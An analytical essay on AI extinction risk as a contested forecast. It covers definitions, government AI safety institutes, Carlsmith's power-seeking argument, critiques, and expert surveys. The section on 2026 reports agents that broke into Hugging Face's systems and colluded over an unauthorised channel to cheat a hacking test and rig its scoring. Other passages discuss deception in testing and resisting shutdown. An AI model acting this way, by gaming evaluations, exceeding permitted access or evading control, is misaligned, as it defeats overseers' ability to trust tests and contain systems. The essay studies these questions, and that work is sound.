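# AI extinction risk as a contested forecast, and its influence on government AI policy

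## What do the terms mean, and what would count as distortion?

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. There are no past cases to count, and expert estimates range from near zero to near certain. Governments still have to set budgets. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society in London in October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said his government had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety (Sunak, 2023). He conceded that some experts think humanity will never lose control of AI, but justified the spending because the consequences would be grave if the danger proved real, and because AI developers themselves were warning of it. He also promised a further £100 million to speed the use of AI against incurable diseases, though there is no accepted formula for dividing money between the two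 purposes.

Worry about extinction has since affected who works in government AI bodies and what those bodies test, though people dispute how much. Critics say it has distorted policy. Supporters answer that officials are responding as they would to any grave risk. Judging the critics' claim requires terms that both sides use in the same sense and an account of what would count as distortion.

### Extinction, existential risk and catastrophe

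Extinction is a demanding standard. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team at RAND, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, concluded that launching all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads on Earth would most likely not cause extinction either. One scenario they could not rule out was AI spreading a combination of engineered pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality across the world, together with some means of killing the communities that had isolated themselves.

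Existential risk includes both extinction and any permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give the example of a stable totalitarian regime that people would survive but could never remove or recover from. AI systems that permanently disempowered humanity would also count. This is the most extreme form of what researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and no one can correct or stop them. People in this field usually use "p(doom)" to mean their own estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, though some mean extinction alone and the time spans vary.

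A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive, such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to make. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at a danger that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. A draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic has shared with members of Congress sets a far lower threshold for government action. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

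Present harms are those caused by AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and loss of jobs. Software that unfairly marks down applicants for work or credit is a common example. Unlike the evidence for extinction risk, the evidence for these harms comes from actual cases. Grey and Segerie point to the AI Incident Database, which catalogues more than 1,000 instances in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

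Official definitions do not always match the philosophers'. In an act of December 2022, the U.S. Congress defined existential risk as only the potential for human extinction. It used a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", for events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Many philosophers would count a permanent tyranny kept in power by AI as an existential risk, but it is not one under the act's definition. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on both kinds of risk every ten years.

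Arguments about who worries about extinction from AI often focus on effective altruism, a social movement, and longtermism, a moral view. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good; some give to malaria charities, and others give priority to AI risk. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. To a longtermist, a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills nearly everyone, because only extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. But a person can fear extinction without being a longtermist, since it would also kill everyone now alive.

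### Why it matters which one people mean

Writers on both sides use these terms interchangeably. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an article by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned of the danger, that appears to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. It also notes that Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere and a critic of such warnings, switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks".

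Confusing extinction policy with other AI policy leads people to misjudge evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Suppose that testers check whether a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. An official who thinks extinction impossible still has good reason to want the result, because an attack that killed ten thousand people would be a disaster. A critic who treats the test as extinction policy will wrongly suppose that refuting the extinction argument removes the reason for testing. A believer who makes the same mistake will take the test as proof that the government has accepted the forecast. Vermeer, who came to the subject as a sceptic, argued in Scientific American that safety research is worth the money even for people who reject the extinction argument,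 because the same methods reduce smaller and more certain harms.

Tests for loss of control look closer to the extinction argument, but they overlap with ordinary security. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems. Baker Botts found no widespread deaths or billion-dollar damage in the incident reports. A security officer will want to prevent a repeat whether or not she expects such systems to eventually cause human extinction.

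The distinction between extinction and a catastrophe that humanity would survive affects how much effort prevention warrants. Grey and Segerie note that some researchers think preventing extinction deserves priority even when the odds are low, because there would be no second attempt. That reasoning does not apply to a survivable catastrophe, which has to be weighed against floods and ordinary epidemics by cost and likelihood, as usual.

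### What NIST and the safety institutes do

Agencies that cannot give companies orders carry out much of the disputed policy. One is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to IEEE's *NIST*, it does not regulate industries. It writes shared definitions, measurement methods and guidelines, which developers and agencies usually adopt by choice.

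Since 2023 NIST has housed the US institute for testing AI. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026, after President Trump renamed the technology "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's duties: making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the list does not mention extinction. The institute also assesses foreign systems, and in April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

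The UK institute does similar work. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Sunak wanted it to examine new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, so that the country would not have to rely on developers "marking their own homework". That breadth is one reason not to treat his £100 million as spending on extinction risk alone. He proposed no new law, saying Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The institute could test the companies' models because the companies had agreed to give it access.

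Testing of AI models in the United States was still voluntary in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to draw up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. This makes it hard for outsiders to check what the testers look for. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make reviews mandatory.

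Voluntary work can still influence vendors. NIST reports that the US institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluations at the point of purchase. If buyers come to rely on these evaluations, vendors will find it hard to refuse testing.

### The statement of May 2023

Philosophers and computer scientists had written about extinction by AI for years; Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. The concern entered mainstream politics on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of extinction by AI, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua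 Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, put the number of signatories at more than 350.

The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces part of the preamble, in which they explained that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that they wanted to "open up discussion". They put the political aim more bluntly in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, where they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", meaning the range of ideas that a politician can take up without seeming extreme. The sentence contains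 no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the odds at one in a thousand could sign beside someone who put them at one in two. The Center went further than its signatories had in its press release, whose headline placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". It also called for action on the damage AI was already doing.

Politicians took up the sentence within months. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that Sunak first responded by mentioning the technology's "massive benefits to the economy and society" alongside the worry. Hayward noted that Sunak's government had promised a "pro-innovation" approach only that March. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address*. Sunak also read it in full in the October speech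 announcing the UK institute.

The statement's effect on policy is harder to establish. Von der Leyen went on to urge quick adoption of the AI Act, which her Commission had already proposed. The US Congress had ordered its assessment of global catastrophic risk, including threats from emerging technologies, five months before the statement came out.

### Four tests of distortion

Concern about extinction plainly influences governments, but it distorts policy only if it causes a departure from sound governance. Farmers, doctors and chipmakers also press governments to adopt their views, and a government that listened to none of them would govern badly. Four tests, each requiring a comparison, can help show whether distortion has occurred: evidence, procedure, crowding out and capture.

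On evidence, the test is whether officials hold this concern to a lower standard of proof than other risks. The fair comparison is with other rare and extreme dangers, such as the asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nuclear war that Congress listed alongside emerging technologies. Governments prepare for asteroid strikes larger than any living person has seen, but geologists can study craters and astronomers can count asteroids. The case for extinction by AI rests largely on argument about machines that do not exist yet. Sunak relied on the developers' own warnings, so it also matters whether a minister would accept the same kind of warning, on the same evidence, from the makers of a drug or a reactor.

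Procedure is easier to check because the rules are written down. An agency fails if it bypassed its normal rules on hiring, grants or disclosure to bring in people or money because of concern about extinction. It can appoint someone who firmly believes in the risk and still pass, if it follows its ordinary process. Comparing an appointment with others of the same kind at the same agency helps show whether the concern caused a breach. If managers routinely bypass the same rule, it did not.

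Crowding out is the loss of attention, money or rules for one problem because another receives them, so any claim that it has happened is a claim about cause. Swoboda and colleagues test such claims by asking whether the alleged effect occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from present harms. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. They apply the test to the claim that talk of existential risk inflates investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the arrival of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry.

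Regulatory capture means bending public rules to serve the firms they should govern. A company's gain from a rule does not prove capture, since a sound rule may also benefit someone. Anthropic's draft bill is hard to judge for this reason. It would bind only the largest developers, which looks like a burden that a large developer has volunteered to carry, but it would also override some state AI laws, which looks like a favour. Whether it is a burden or a favour depends on what Congress and the states would have done without it. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the risks of their products, so AI executives who emphasise theirs are either departing from that pattern of self-interest or seeking the same advantage in a different way.

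The hardest comparison is with the policy a government would have made if no one had worried about extinction. Nobody can observe that policy, but a change of government offers an approximation. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", as Hindustan Times reports, yet under him the US institute still has the job of evaluating biological and chemical risks. This is some evidence that such tests do not depend on a belief in extinction risk, although agencies also continue work out of habit.

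Lobbying by other interests is a more practical standard for judging distortion. Evidence that people worried about extinction paid for experts, met ministers and saw allies take office would show only that they lobbied. To show distortion, a critic would have to find that they used methods or got results that officials would not have tolerated from a chipmaker or a drug company.

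## Which claims about the future does the extinction argument need?

The main argument for extinction by AI is a chain of predictions. Developers will be able to build very capable systems that pursue goals, and companies will have strong reasons to use them. Some of these systems will pursue goals that nobody intended. Power is useful for almost any goal, so they will try to acquire it. People will fail to stop them, and the loss of control will be permanent. Anyone who rejects one of these predictions can reject this argument.

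Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, and critics still treat it as a leading version of the argument. His premises concern AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they model reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. Carlsmith set the deadline at 2070 so that many readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were true.

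### Carlsmith's calculation

Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column gives the total if that one premise were certain and the others stayed the same.

| Premise | Claim, by 2070 | Probability | Total if certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility | Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 6.4% |
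| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
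| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent. Halving any one of them halves the result, to about 2.6 percent. Only the probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment can be doubled, since the others already exceed 50 percent. Doubling one of these two gives about 10 percent, and doubling both gives about 21 percent. So a reader who thinks Carlsmith's estimate is far too low probably disagrees with him about how hard it is to build a system that won't seek power, or about whether people could recover once some systems had sought it.

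When Carlsmith put low and high guesses into the same calculation, the total ran from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He also noted that the people he talks to most often about the subject tend to worry about it already. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to more than 10 percent, but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

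Multiplying the premises' probabilities can make a danger look smaller than it is. Six premises at 90 percent each give a total of 53 percent, but at 60 percent each they give less than 5 percent. People are often reluctant to say 90 percent about anything, so extra premises tend to lower the total. They may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Anyone judging the disempowerment premise should picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and which has evidently handled AI badly so far.

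A chain of premises also covers only one route to catastrophe, so its probability understates the total risk if there are others. Three independent routes, at 5 percent each, would together give about 14 percent. Carlsmith agrees and describes his figure as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two for cases that do not fit his premises, and he leaves out cases in which AI gives dangerous power to people. Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), considers that power the fundamental danger. He argues that very advanced AI would make dangerous technologies easier to create, and that people are wrong to dismiss existential risk because they find rogue AI implausible.

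*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and the reviewer suspects that this framing leads people to low numbers. The reviewer would rather ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith answered similar objections in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he wrote that not splitting a claim into parts can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He also tried a version with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. That agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the numbers to be consistent with the longer version.

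### Can developers build such systems, and will companies use them?

Carlsmith's 65 percent for feasibility came from his own forecast, which drew on colleagues' research, and he did not defend it in the report. The general argument for it is that computers are less physically constrained than brains. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer can fill a warehouse and run millions of times faster. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), however, Mohamed El Louadi described that year's models as narrow statistical artefacts that lacked the properties a takeover would require.

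Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, incoherent, but they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They mainly dispute the extinction argument's later claim that greater capability leads to power.

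Carlsmith gave the incentives premise 80 percent because the ability to plan seems useful, or even necessary, for much of the work that people want AI to do. The premise does not require anyone to want a dangerous system. A factory has an incentive to make flammable tables if those are the cheapest it can make, even though customers would prefer fireproof ones. The remaining 20 percent covers the possibility that collections of narrow tools could do the work just as well.

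Narayanan and Kapoor think the market punishes dangerous products more than this suggests. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also rate Waymo as the leader on safety among makers of self-driving cars, while its competitor Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. They conclude that where errors have serious consequences, companies adopt AI slowly or lose business. These examples are good evidence of how customers and regulators treat a finished product, but weaker evidence of what a developer will run internally before selling it.

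### The dispute over speed

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and so on until machines far surpassed human intelligence. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require this "intelligence explosion", but one would make his disempowerment premise more likely, because people would have less time to learn from smaller failures before facing a larger one.

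El Louadi reviewed the record up to November 2025 and found no case of sustained self-improvement. In experiments, modest gains levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers had conceived every major advance. He also noted that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The exam is a poor measure for this comparison because no model can score above 100 percent, so gains must shrink as scores approach it.

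El Louadi's review also has a narrower target than its conclusion suggests. It tries to refute a chain of claims that begins with an intelligence explosion, but someone who rejects the explosion can still accept Carlsmith's premises, which allow for gradual progress. El Louadi calls the whole thesis an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. He may be right about whom the thesis helps, but it could still be true.

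Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and that self-improving methods may be possible. They expect automation to increase gradually, without a single moment when the process takes off. They also think better methods would meet limits outside the laboratory. The program AlphaZero learned games such as chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop of practice and improvement but needed more than two decades, because mistakes could kill people. Drug trials and economic policy have the same problem, since society will not allow thousands of reckless experiments at once.

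Narayanan and Kapoor are also wary of forecasts with precise dates. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that passing an exam is weak evidence that a machine can do a professional's job.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, disputes most of this. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that AI progress faces strict speed limits and that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since a developer that had automated its own research could have far more capable systems in its data centres while hospitals and law firms had barely changed. Slow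 adoption elsewhere would then delay the economic benefits without giving people outside the company much more time to prepare.

### Would the systems seek power?

An AI system can learn something other than what its developers meant to teach it, which researchers call misalignment. David Thorstad's critique of the extinction argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), gives several small examples. An agent rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when it was later placed somewhere with many keys. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a far more capable machine making the same kind of mistake. Asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials.

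Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a useful system with no tendency to seek power. He still gave alignment difficulty a probability of only 40 percent, because it is enough for a system to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers can restrict its abilities, monitor it and test it. Tests should reveal many problems unless the system hides them to get released, and he is unsure how common such deception would be. He worries more that some companies will release systems they do not fully trust, because they misjudge how well they can control them or fear losing to a competitor.

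Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but doubts that it will be severe enough. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He also argues that modern language models understand instructions far better than the simple agents in the examples. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model will do on its own during a long task.

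The power-seeking premise depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as money, computing power or continued operation, are useful for a very wide range of goals. Thorstad's main objection is that an agent need not pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people who pursue money or influence have no interest in ruling the world. The extinction argument requires what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

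Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2021. They imagined an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, and they defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, a state has more power if the agent can do well from it whatever its goals turn out to be.

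Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, states with more options give an agent at least as much power as states with fewer. For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or settle permanently in one of three other states, and each of the four states gets a different reward at random. "Off" gets the largest reward only one time in four, so an agent that cares about the long run will usually avoid switching itself off. They conjectured from their results that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

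Thorstad replies that the theorem covers only avoiding shutdown, which falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also offers a counterexample that replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does nothing but count sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would then favour going there. So either developers have an easy way to keep agents harmless, or counting states is a bad way to predict what an agent will do.

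Thorstad's last objection is the most damaging. Turner's result concerns randomly shuffled rewards, but training does not assign values at random. For example, Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. Listing other crimes he might commit against her, however many, would not make him any more likely to commit one.

Thorstad shows that the leading arguments do not establish a general tendency to seize control, but some systems might still try. Thorstad asks for evidence about a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's premise requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. If a great many systems are running, a rare fault could be enough to satisfy that premise. Anyone who defends the extinction argument this way has to give up the claim that power-seeking naturally results from intelligence, and must instead find out how often particular training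 methods produce it.

### Could people regain control?

Carlsmith saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He thought it plausible that smaller failures would come earlier, in which AI systems stole money or took over infrastructure and people contained them. Such failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. He pointed out that nuclear accidents had helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning for ethical reasons.

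He nevertheless gave the disempowerment premise 40 percent. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also work against the people trying to contain it. Such a system might behave well for years after its release, then resist once resistance was worth the risk. Safer designs may cost more or do less, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Engineers in other fields already have methods for this, such as limiting a program's access to what its task requires, installing automatic cut-offs, monitoring for unusual behaviour and making actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an important engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining a model's internal workings. They also expect a system that takes orders too literally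 to be caught early. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two falsifiable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second matters to the extinction argument because a system without a body may need human help, and Carlsmith lists persuasion, payment and blackmail as ways to get it. The persuasion prediction is hard to test. In one study, an AI model tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the study uninformative because people often give to charity anyway.

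"AI as Normal Technology" classifies catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could tell us. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before better measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project rejects giving risks lower priority because they are speculative, and also denies that control is enough without alignment. The asteroid comparison is also imperfect because astronomers could track YR4 without changing its course, whereas people will keep redesigning AI systems while others study them.

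*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the race between AI and its overseers as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at a given time and C_control(t) is society's ability to understand, restrict and interrupt them. The formula is only schematic, because neither quantity has an agreed unit. The paper adds that a widening gap does not by itself mean that control is inadequate, and that control could become inadequate even if AI never surpassed humans at everything.

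A loss of control over AI could be temporary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once someone activates a superintelligent system without solving alignment, nobody will ever be able to take back control or change its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's reason was that such a system would stop people from replacing it. This is plausible if the system is powerful enough to defeat every later attempt to replace it. A weaker system might still do immense damage but leave people able to recover. Carlsmith considers a future in which humans share power with systems they cannot remove, though he doubts it would be stable.

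### From disempowerment to extinction

None of Carlsmith's six premises requires anyone to die. The last is that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gave it a 95 percent probability but admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much. Thorstad cites Adam Bales, who distinguishes three senses of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

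An argument for extinction therefore needs a seventh premise, that the systems in control would kill everyone or let them die. Believers expect this mainly because killing people would be useful to a system if they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources, or because a system might neglect the food, water and air that people need. Carlsmith notes, however, that a system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services, and that developers might succeed in removing any willingness to harm people directly even if other unwanted tendencies remained. RAND researchers who studied nuclear war and engineered diseases also found that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. If the seventh premise had a 50 percent chance of being true, Carlsmith's original 5 percent would become about 2.6 percent for extinction by this route.

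### What AI agents did in 2026

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as more specific claims, including one that some AI systems will detect whether they are in training or in use. When Carlsmith wrote in 2021, evidence about misaligned systems came largely from games and simple experiments, but by late 2026 it also came from an attack on a real company.

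In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents stole data over several days, according to PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026), and Hugging Face alerted the FBI. Two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

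In a post with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) summarised his and the other investigators' findings. About 1,200 agents running in separate test environments communicated through an unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat on a test of hacking ability within four hours, then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheating.

This is good evidence that capable agents can pursue an unintended goal together for days at a time. It also fits a modest version of instrumental convergence, since the agents' unauthorised activity was a means to a better score. And it is some evidence against Thorstad's argument that language models are much less likely to exploit badly specified goals because they understand what people mean. However, at least one agent did behave as he would expect. According to a passage that readers discussed under the LessWrong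 post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, it judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

The security company Bitdefender blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its testing system and objected to reports of AI "going rogue". Poor isolation explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why they did. The incident also counts against one part of "AI as Normal Technology", in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from putting AI into use, after systems have earned trust in less important work. These agents caused harm during a test, and they had not been entrusted with Hugging Face's computers.

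The evidence on correction favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Hugging Face detected the attack and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), cancelled the affected credentials, strengthened its defences and changed its alerts so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. Nothing suggests that the agents gained lasting control of anything or that people could not stop them. Baker Botts put the damage below $1 billion, far short of Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion.

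One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last. Carlsmith doubted that damage would reach a trillion dollars partly because he thought people might respond adequately to warning shots. So whether the attack should raise or lower his total depends largely on what developers and governments do next. Outsiders also have a limited view of what happened. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report, although they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from exceptions they identified. A reader on LessWrong called the terms far too restrictive and wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

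The incentives premise is now largely empirical, since a leading company has run more than a thousand planning agents at once. The feasibility premise is becoming empirical too, because researchers can test whether a system outperforms the best humans at a particular task, though they still disagree about which tasks bring real power. Treating both premises as certain while keeping Carlsmith's other numbers would raise his estimate from 5 percent to about 10 percent. Alignment difficulty is partly empirical. Developers have seen capable agents actually misbehave, but they don't yet know whether this becomes rarer or more dangerous as systems improve. Trillion-dollar damage, permanent disempowerment and extinction all remain forecasts, as does the claim that AI research will accelerate itself beyond people's ability to respond.

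## How far apart are expert estimates, and can policy rest on them?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports numerical estimates from other insiders. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent without giving a time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Estimates from outside the companies vary even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites 99 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and less than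 1 percent from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI.

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Williams's figure assumes that governments do nothing, while Irving's could cover a decade or a thousand years. But people also disagree when they answer the same question, and some doubt that anyone can answer it. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

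### What AI researchers answer

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. In October 2023 it collected predictions from 2,778 of them, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analysed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

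The two averages differ because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent. The mean is 16.4 percent, and the two highest answers account for almost three quarters of it. The median is the better measure of what a typical researcher thinks. The mean gives more weight to the most worried, which is reasonable only if they know something the others don't.

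AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. On the same question, the median doubled to 10 percent while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The answers were more than 18 months old on publication, so they do not reflect researchers' reactions to the attack on Hugging Face.

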